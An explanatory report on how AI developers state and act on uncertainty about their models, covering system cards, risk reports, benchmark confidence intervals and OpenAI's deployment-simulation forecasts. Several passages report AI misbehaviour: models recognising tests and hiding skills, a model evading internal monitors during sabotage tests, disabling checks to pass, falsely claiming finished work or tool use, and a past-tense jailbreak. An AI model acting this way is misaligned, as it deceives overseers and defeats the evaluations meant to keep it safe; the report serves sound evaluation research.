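# How AI developers communicate and act on uncertainty about their systems' limitations

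## What developers can know about a model's limits, and where they say it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta develop large AI models, which are general-purpose programs that write text and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. When a developer releases a new model, it knows only part of what the model can do and how it will fail. The developer communicates this uncertainty by stating how sure it is about the model's abilities, its error rates and the harm it could cause. It acts on the uncertainty by using the state of the evidence to decide who gets the model, when, and under what safeguards. Customers, governments and investors depend on the developer for both, since it holds most of the test results and knows how it built the model.

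### Why the maker does not know in advance

Engineers write a conventional program line by line and can check it against a specification, a document that sets out what the program should do. Developers make AI models by deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, explains that these models learn from examples instead of hand-written instructions. The developer chooses the data and a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word in a passage. During training, an algorithm reduces the model's mistakes by adjusting the strengths of its billions or trillions of internal connections. Developers don't write the code for specific abilities, such as explaining tax law, or habits, such as flattering the user.

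The training objective only partly matches the developer's purpose, because predicting the next word well differs from giving accurate, useful help. Developers also cannot read the finished model's abilities off its internals. What the model has learned is spread across a great many connections, and Bengio and colleagues judge current techniques for tracing an answer back to its causes unreliable. Developers therefore have to build the model and test it to find out what it can do, and they may still have to infer where a skill came from. Anthropic had not trained its Claude Sonnet 5 model for hacking, and wrote in June 2026 that any skill at it "likely emerges from its general capabilities".

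Developers can learn only so much from testing because an AI model's success at one task often doesn't predict its success at another. People's abilities are often more predictable, and an employer can assume that someone who passed a law exam can also count the chairs in a room. Bengio and colleagues call the models' uneven abilities "jagged". On evidence published before December 2025, leading models passed professional licensing exams in law and medicine yet struggled to count the objects in a picture. Adding an irrelevant detail to a mathematics problem could markedly lower their accuracy. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Newer models have different gaps, but developers still have to look for them one at a time.

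After a model's release, users try things that no tester thought of. Researchers found that rewording a harmful request in the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. Others adjusted language models to sound warmer, as a business might for customer service, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores hardly changed on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. A model can also become more capable after testing when users connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power on each answer.

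### Three kinds of limit

A model cannot do some tasks at all. A chatbot can write a recipe but cannot cook the dinner, and Bengio and colleagues listed useful household work by robots among the things that general-purpose AI could not yet do. Claims like these go out of date quickly. The same list included mathematics problems that need novel insight, and by September 2026 OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* credited the model with helping to solve long-open mathematical problems. One success disproves a claim that a model cannot do something, and repeated failures may show only that the testers used poor prompts or gave up early.

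A model can do other tasks, but unreliably. It may answer most questions about an airline's fares correctly and then describe a discount for bereaved passengers that the airline does not offer. Bengio and colleagues document a failure of this kind. A traveller needs to know how often the model is wrong, on what kinds of question, and the margin of error in that estimate (since any test covers only a sample), rather than just whether the model can do the task.

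Finally, a model may do something harmful or help someone else to do it. An assistant with access to a user's photographs might send a private one to an outside service. A swindler might ask for a convincing fake letter from a bank and get it. In the swindler's case, the model does more harm if it writes well. A poor score on a test of dangerous skills is therefore reassuring, but only if the testers tried hard to get a good one. Bengio and colleagues note that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a particular dangerous task.

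The categories overlap when the stakes are high, because an error rate that a student revising for a test might tolerate would endanger a patient. Leading models pass medical exams, yet in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

### Calibrated claims, overclaiming and underclaiming

A claim is calibrated when its author states it with as much confidence as the evidence supports. Suppose a developer makes ten statements about a new model, each with 90% confidence. If nine prove true, the developer's confidence was about right. If only six do, it was probably too high, because if each statement really were 90% likely and independent of the others, six or fewer would prove true only about 1.3% of the time. All ten would prove true about 35% of the time, so a perfect score would not show that the developer was underconfident.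 A perfect score on ten statements made with 60% confidence would show underconfidence, because it would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time.

Developers rarely give outsiders the means to do this sum. They usually state their judgements about severe risks in words. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One reader may take "low" to mean one chance in a hundred, and another one in a million. A developer's confidence can also fall while its rating stays the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the same document, points out that the company kept its rating for automated research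 at "low" but with less conviction, because models were scoring too near the top of its best tests for those tests to measure them any longer. Some statements are too vague to be wrong. "The model may make mistakes" will be true of every model for years to come and doesn't help anyone decide when to check a model's work.

A claim can be true and still be stated with more confidence than the evidence supports. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The risk may well have been very low, but METR objected to how Anthropic got from the evidence to that rating.

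Overclaiming is saying that a system is more capable or safer than the evidence shows. It can lead a clinic to trust a tool that is not ready, or a company to skip a safeguard it needs. Underclaiming, the opposite error, also misleads people, even when it seems modest or prudent. A developer that understates a model's hacking ability leaves the owners of vulnerable computers unprepared, and one that understates a model's safety may keep a useful tool from people who would have benefited. A dire warning can also promote a product, because calling it dangerous implies that it is powerful. Ortutay (2026) observes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

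The same sentence can lead one reader to expect too much of a model and another to expect too little. Suppose a developer writes, "The model answers biology questions at expert level." A laboratory manager may read this as a promise of expert help at the bench, which exam questions do not test. Bengio and colleagues describe a general tendency for such tests to overstate practical usefulness. In one study, a coding agent produced working code that people then had to put considerable effort into fixing before a real project could use it. A biosecurity official may read the same sentence as the upper limit of what the model can do. But the model may be capable of more if the testers gave it no tools and little time, or if it recognised the test and performed below its ability, as some models have done in experiments.

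What a developer claims about its model is separate from the confidence the model expresses in its answers. Bengio and colleagues report that even leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates. A developer's claim can be well calibrated even if the model is not. For example, a developer might correctly report that when its model puts its confidence at 90%, it is right about 60% of the time.

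### Where developers speak

The custom of publishing a document with each model goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues. Researchers had discovered errors in commercial systems, such as face recognition that failed more often on darker-skinned women, only after the systems were in use. In response, the paper proposed a one- or two-page "model card" giving a model's intended uses, the uses it was unsuited to, and its test results broken down by group.

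Developers now make claims about their models in several other places as well, to different readers and under different pressures.

| Where | Chief readers | What pulls on the wording |
|---|---|---|
| System card, published with a model | Researchers, policymakers, technical staff at business customers | The wish to show that the release was sound without helping rivals or attackers |
| Risk report, covering all of a developer's models at intervals | Outside reviewers, policymakers, the developer's own management | The need to justify carrying on, before reviewers who may disagree |
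| Launch post | Prospective users, journalists | Competition with other developers' newest models |
| Advertisement | Consumers and business buyers | Sales, within what advertising law permits |
| Executive's remark | Journalists, investors, politicians, followers online | Attention and influence, in few words and usually with no test attached |
| Investor filing | Prospective shareholders, securities regulators | The legal duty to disclose whatever might hurt the investment |

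Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect 'em all?* and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, far longer than the original page or two. Some focus on benchmark scores, and others on safety tests or the decision to release. As The AI Research Center points out in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, the label "system card" has no fixed meaning, and a card is an uncertified disclosure by the developer. The essay also relays a complaint from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that readers have to work out whether a gap in a card is something the developer does not know or chose to leave out.

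A risk report can cover matters unrelated to a product launch. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February and a successor in August. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in the August report an internal model that it had no plans to release, and an eleven-month lapse in the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

OpenAI's tone varied widely across its statements about GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026. Its launch post introduced Astra as the smartest and most aligned model in the world. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also called the model better aligned than its predecessor, but listed among its main findings that Astra had become harder to monitor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. Six days later, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures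 "does not establish reliability across settings". These statements are consistent, but someone who read only the post's opening line would be more confident than the evidence allows. A launch post can at least direct readers to the fuller record. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 presented feedback from early customers and referred readers to the system card for the full safety tests.

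Executives' remarks are the shortest claims and the hardest to check, and they include warnings as well as boasts. Campsie and colleagues collected some from the week of Astra's release, including a post that hailed the model as "moving into the AGI era". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed test. Ortutay reports that in the same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that in six months to a year an AI might be able to direct a large number of agents to take over the whole internet. His forecast does have a deadline, so people can check it when that date arrives.

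Investor filings discuss risks more than advertisements do. When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it gave 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words in that section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned there that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. That is a grave admission, but it describes only a possibility. A company that must list whatever could go wrong has little reason to rank the dangers by likelihood, so the length of the list is little evidence of how probable the company thinks any item is. The list is also written for investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that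 the company said little in it about the risks to everyone else.

### Uncertainty in what developers do

A developer can also show doubt by delaying a model, restricting who may use it, monitoring it after release, or withdrawing it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. None of those companies had shown that its model was dangerous in this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. The form for general use has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

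Such measures take money and time, so they are harder to fake than a cautious statement. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that holds a model back for further tests may lose customers to a less careful rival. But restricted access doesn't always reflect caution, because computing power is scarce and a developer without enough of it has a commercial reason to limit access whatever it believes about the risks.

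OpenAI was more cautious in handling Astra than in its launch post, which introduced the model as the most aligned in the world. It began with a period of restricted internal use, paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task. It then extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model operates tools, at what it called "significant compute cost".

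## Testing a model and stating the margin of error

To find out how well a model answers science questions, a developer usually starts with a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The developer puts every question to the model and calculates the share it answers correctly, say 85%. That score covers only those 198 questions, and users will ask others, so the developer also has to estimate how much the score might have differed with different questions of the same sort.

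### From a score to an interval

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The score is then an estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole pool. The standard error measures how much that estimate would typically vary from one draw to the next. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error is

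√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 85% on 198 questions, p(1 − p) is 0.1275. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives about 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which here is about 5 points, so it runs from 80% to 90%. If the developer repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

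Readers need to know which kind of error bar a chart shows. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and tracks benchmarks, plots one standard error on either side of each score. Such a bar includes the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

The usual formula is unreliable on small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the margin of error, even though 20 questions cannot prove that the model never makes a mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the true value. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained that value only 92.5% of the time. The researchers recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 84% to 100%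 when a model answers all 20 questions correctly. Small tests are common where experts have to write the questions, and one widely used mathematics competition has only 15 problems.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent of one another. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

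Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect with school mathematics problems generated from templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points from one draw to the next. With 10 versions of each of 10 templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.24 points. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed the same width and contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu's remedy is to multiply the standard error by

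√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

where V is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same template. Earlier results put ρ at 0.74, so the multiplier for ten versions was 2.77. It raised the standard error from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the spread that Qiu had measured. A developer should therefore report how many separate sources its questions came from, as well as how many questions there were.

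### Comparing two models

Suppose a new model answers 174 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly and its predecessor answers 168, a lead of three points. If the developer treats the two scores as independent, it can square their standard errors, add them and take the square root. This gives a standard error of 3.4 points for the lead and a 95% interval of plus or minus 6.8 points, so the new model could be anywhere from nearly 4 points worse to nearly 10 points better.

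That calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The developer can remove much of the effect of this shared difficulty by comparing the models question by question. A question that both models got right, or both got wrong, counts as a difference of zero. If the models disagreed on 20 questions, with the new one right on 13 and the old one on 7, the margin shrinks to 4.4 points, but the lead could still be luck. If they disagreed on only six, with the new model right on all of them, the margin would be 2.4 points and the interval would exclude zero. The totals are 174 and 168 in both cases, so outsiders cannot judge the lead from them alone.

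Miller advises evaluators to calculate, before testing, whether a benchmark is large enough to answer their question. If two models score 85% and 88%, a developer who compares the scores without pairing the models' answers question by question would need roughly 2,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the lead. GPQA Diamond has about 200. Leaderboards can also show false leads because they compare many pairs of models. Ten equally good models make 45 pairs, and testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about two false leads on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the question-by-question method to several models at once.

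### What repeated runs add

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, so ten runs of a 198-question test give a less precise score than one run of a test with 1,980 similar questions. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Compared with a single run, two runs reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds, which would shorten the interval by about 42%.

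Repeated runs help more when the developer also compares models question by question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Either comparing the models question by question or averaging many runs lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

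The precision a developer can claim also depends on which kind of accuracy it reports. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. With enough runs, a developer can measure accuracy on the fixed benchmark almost exactly, but accuracy on the wider range stays uncertain until the developer adds questions. One model can therefore be clearly ahead of another on GPQA Diamond without being clearly better at that kind of science question.

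Repeated runs also show how consistent a model's answers are. In NIST's analysis, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but their answers to a given question varied less from run to run on the table problems. The averages don't show this difference, which matters to a customer who will ask the same question every morning.

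### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often look for events that should almost never happen, such as an assistant revealing a customer's password. If the event happens in a share p of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| True failure rate | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
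| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A developer that runs 1,000 tests will miss a one-in-a-thousand failure more than a third of the time. After a clean result, the developer can calculate the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of tests, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives approximately 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. The true number may be far smaller, or zero, but 1,000 clean tests are not enough to establish that.

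Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. AI developers face the same question about their detection methods, because an automated grader that misses half the password leaks will too often report none. The bound also holds only for uses like the ones tested, so a thousand polite requests reveal little about how the model responds when someone tries to trick it.

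A test that finds no failures can be strong evidence about common failures but almost worthless evidence about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates this with AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to produce a clean result as one that gives them 1% of the time. When the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it tells the developer very little about which rate is correct. Kaur concludes that, for the rarest and most serious harms, developers need evidence other than ever-larger benchmarks.

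Improving a test can provide more evidence than adding prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a skilled team can break an unsafe model nine times out of ten and a safe one only one time in ten. One failed attempt by that team is as informative as roughly 4,400 clean results from a fixed benchmark aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. If the team could break safe and unsafe models equally often, a failed attempt would provide no evidence about whether the model was safe.

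Readers can do this arithmetic only if the developer states what it counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares selected results from leading developers and finds that they used different units. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. These counts can't be used directly in the 3/n rule as independent trials, because a thousand attempts at one task mostly show how the model handles that task. A "0%" reported without counts is even harder to interpret, since it might mean no failures in 20 trials, no failures in 20,000, or a few failures that the developer rounded down.

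### Errors that no interval covers

These formulas account only for chance error. A developer can run a flawed test thousands of times and get a precise but wrong score, so it also has to consider whether the test's flaws raise or lower the score.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, usually makes the model look more capable than it is, because it may remember an answer that it could not have worked out. Epoch AI warns of this especially for MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, because developers have trained many models on material that may overlap with it. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) estimates that such overlap makes a fixed public test's scores meaningless after six to twelve months. When outsiders cannot inspect the training data, they have difficulty establishing how much contamination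 has inflated a score.

Keeping test questions secret helps, but some developers may have more access than others. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, and has exclusive access to part of it, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

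Models can also find answers during the test. In a newsletter post on the difficulties of running benchmarks, Epoch AI describes agents with web access that come across the original questions or copies of them online. Other shortcuts include disabling the checks a program is supposed to pass. A developer that looks only at the final score will count these shortcuts as successes, so it has to read records of what the model did.

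Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. A few older models scored about 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, because they put their answers in the wrong format and the marking program gave them no credit. A poor choice of answer format or scaffold can lower a model's score by more than the margin of error on a typical test.

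A developer can also overdo elicitation. If it keeps adjusting its prompts on the same questions used for the final score, the prompts may end up suiting only those questions, which would make the score too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends tuning on one set of questions and keeping another unseen until the end.

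Evaluation awareness usually makes a model look safer than it is. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, or hide a dangerous skill. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and warned that developers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test" catches some cases, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. More tests may not help either. If the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a thousand clean results give little more evidence about its behaviour in real use than one would.

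A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. A large improvement in ability can then move the score by only a point or two, which hides differences between models. Epoch AI added a harder mathematics test when scores on MATH Level 5 neared the maximum. In a test of dangerous skills, a score near the maximum shows that the model has at least the ability needed to pass but doesn't set an upper limit on that ability. Anthropic became less confident in its August 2026 risk rating for this reason.

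Faulty questions usually lower scores, because a model can solve a problem correctly and still be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Experts can badly underestimate how many questions are faulty, as happened with FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, rechecked a random sample of problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later used 10% as a cautious assumption. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

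According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcements, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. The old benchmark was therefore roughly right about which model was ahead but understated how much advanced mathematics AI could do. The early estimate that 1 in 20 problems had errors came from a random sample, so a statistician could have calculated a confidence interval for it, but that interval would have accounted only for chance in which problems were sampled, not for errors the reviewers missed.

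Tests that differ from real work usually make a model look more useful than it is. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models do on tests before release and how they perform, or what risks they pose, in actual use. Exam questions are short and complete, and each has an agreed answer. At work, someone may have to deal with missing information, respond to a client who changes the request, and recover from a mistake made an hour earlier. Bengio and colleagues note that leading models still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

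Averaging several test scores can hide a weakness that matters in practice. Gilda and Gilda give the example of a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy. Its average of 0.79 is fairly high, but much of what it writes may be false. When they ranked 54 models on ten public tests, first by average score and then by each model's lowest score, no model was in the top five of both rankings.

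### What the guidance asks for and what developers do

Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommended in 2024 that evaluators report the number of questions and the standard error with every score, and the question-by-question difference when comparing models. Government bodies have since taken up the subject. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, and the International Network still cited it as a draft when it published its own advice in July. The network asks evaluators to run each question several times, report the uncertainty and keep full records. It also asks them to check automated graders against human judgement and report any sign that a model recognised the test. Gilda and Gilda propose attaching an expiry date to every score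 as well, though they concede that a developer could rerun an old test to make its results look fresh.

Developers have been slow to adopt even the simplest of these practices. Miller found in 2024 that they usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead was statistically significant. He called Meta's report on its Llama 3 models a notable exception because it gave confidence intervals, but he judged some of them too narrow because Meta had not accounted for groups of related questions. Wang, who works at Meta, pointed out that many differences between models in that report were too small to be significant by Meta's own method. In July 2026, *evalci* (2026), which introduces free software for these calculations, still described evaluation scores as largely lacking error bars.

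Readers can't always rely on published error bars. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found standard errors in typical evaluations were 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error were half the correct size, an interval labelled 95% would contain the true value only about 67% of the time.

### Two wordings of one result

Take again the new model that answered 174 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly, against 168 for its predecessor, with 20 questions on which they disagreed. A launch post might put it this way:

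> "Our new model is better at science than the model it replaces."

This turns a six-question lead on one multiple-choice test into a claim about science in general, and gives the reader no way to tell how easily chance could have produced it. The evidence supports a narrower statement:

> "We ran both models once on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, with the same prompt and settings. The new model answered 174 correctly and the old one 168, a lead of 3.0 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question gives a 95% interval for the lead of −1.4 to +7.4 points, so we can't tell from this test which model is better. We have not ruled out that either model saw some of the questions in training. The test does not measure laboratory work."

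## Predicting how often a model will fail, then checking the prediction

A developer can calculate a careful margin of error for a safety test and still not know how often a fault will occur after release. Testers choose most safety prompts because they are likely to make the model fail, which most users are not trying to do. To estimate the failure rate after release, the developer needs a sample of ordinary use.

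### Why hard prompts don't give failure rates

A model can fail far more often on difficult test cases than it is predicted to fail in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy in 17.8% of a set of conversations built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. For conversations like those in ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that the model would break the policy in 0.056% of its replies. The first rate is more than 300 times the second, and OpenAI warned that error rates on the difficult set are "not representative of average production traffic".

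A better score on hard prompts does not necessarily mean fewer failures in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared the two for several OpenAI models and found that they often changed differently. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of such answers in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Neither model gave an unsafe answer to the hard prompts about extremism, yet extremist content in real use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies.

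Safety tests also cover only the faults someone has thought of, and models easily recognise many of the invented scenarios as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from six groups of standard evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried a more direct approach that they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

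1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new fault to their list, fix the instructions that a grading model will use to recognise each fault, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
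5. After release, they run the same grading instructions on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a user had asked GPT-5.2 for a museum's opening hours. The researchers would delete GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it, and have GPT-5.4 answer instead. If GPT-5.4 claimed to have read the museum's website when it had not, the grading model would count that as one case of lying about a tool.

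To measure how far a forecast rate r1 is from the actual rate r2, the researchers calculate

max(r1/r2, r2/r1)

which means dividing the larger rate by the smaller. A perfect forecast scores 1. If a fault occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. A ratio suits rare faults because a miss of 10 per 100,000 hardly matters for a fault that occurs 300 times per 100,000, but matters a great deal for one that occurs once.

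The ratio has no finite value if one of the rates is zero. The researchers therefore calculate each rate as

(K + 1/2)/(N + 1)

where K is the number of faulty replies and N is the number of replies they examined. If they find no faults in 200,000 replies, the formula gives 0.25 per 100,000. With hundreds of faults, the adjustment makes almost no difference.

### What the forecasts got right

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done. The earliest simulation used conversations with GPT-5, so the study forecast only the three later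 releases, making 60 forecasts in all.

OpenAI's public summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of about 1.5. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. The researchers could therefore tell common faults from rare ones. The correlation is a weaker guide to the accuracy of any single forecast, because forecasts that were all exactly ten times too high would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

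Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know which faults will become more common. Williams and colleagues could compare their simulation with the hard-prompt tests in nine categories of disallowed content. Across the three releases, the actual rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 13 times. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the hard-prompt tests correctly predicted 7.

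With only thirteen cases, both methods' success rates are uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval is 67% to 99% for the simulation and 29% to 77% for the hard-prompt tests. The simulation's whole lead also came from two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. No model had given an unsafe answer to the hard prompts about extremism, so those tests could not detect any of the three large changes in that category. The hard-prompt tests also predicted the wrong direction for two changes in violent wrongdoing. The two methods did equally well on the other eight changes.

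*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, attributes the 92% success rate to the study of GPT-5.4. But only four of the 13 changes come from that release. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the hard-prompt tests predicted two. The researchers made the other nine predictions for models that OpenAI had already released. Across every category they tracked, the success rate on large changes was 84%.

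### Where the forecasts failed

A developer can make a forecast with almost no effort by assuming that each fault will be as common as it was in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better overall. Williams and colleagues scored each method by how improbable the counts they later observed were under its forecasts. This score heavily penalises a forecast of almost zero for a fault that turns out to be common. Their test gave a p-value of 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

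Individual categories varied widely, as these examples show. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and each error is the factor by which the estimate missed the actual rate.

| Fault | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Error of the forecast | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
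| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning had marked as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most for judging risk, but a developer does not know before release which rates will change. A forecast of a large change is not a reliable guide either. OpenAI forecast a rate of calculator hacking well below GPT-5.2's, and the actual rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's.

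In calculator hacking, a model uses its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. OpenAI's models began doing this with GPT-5.1. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would do it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

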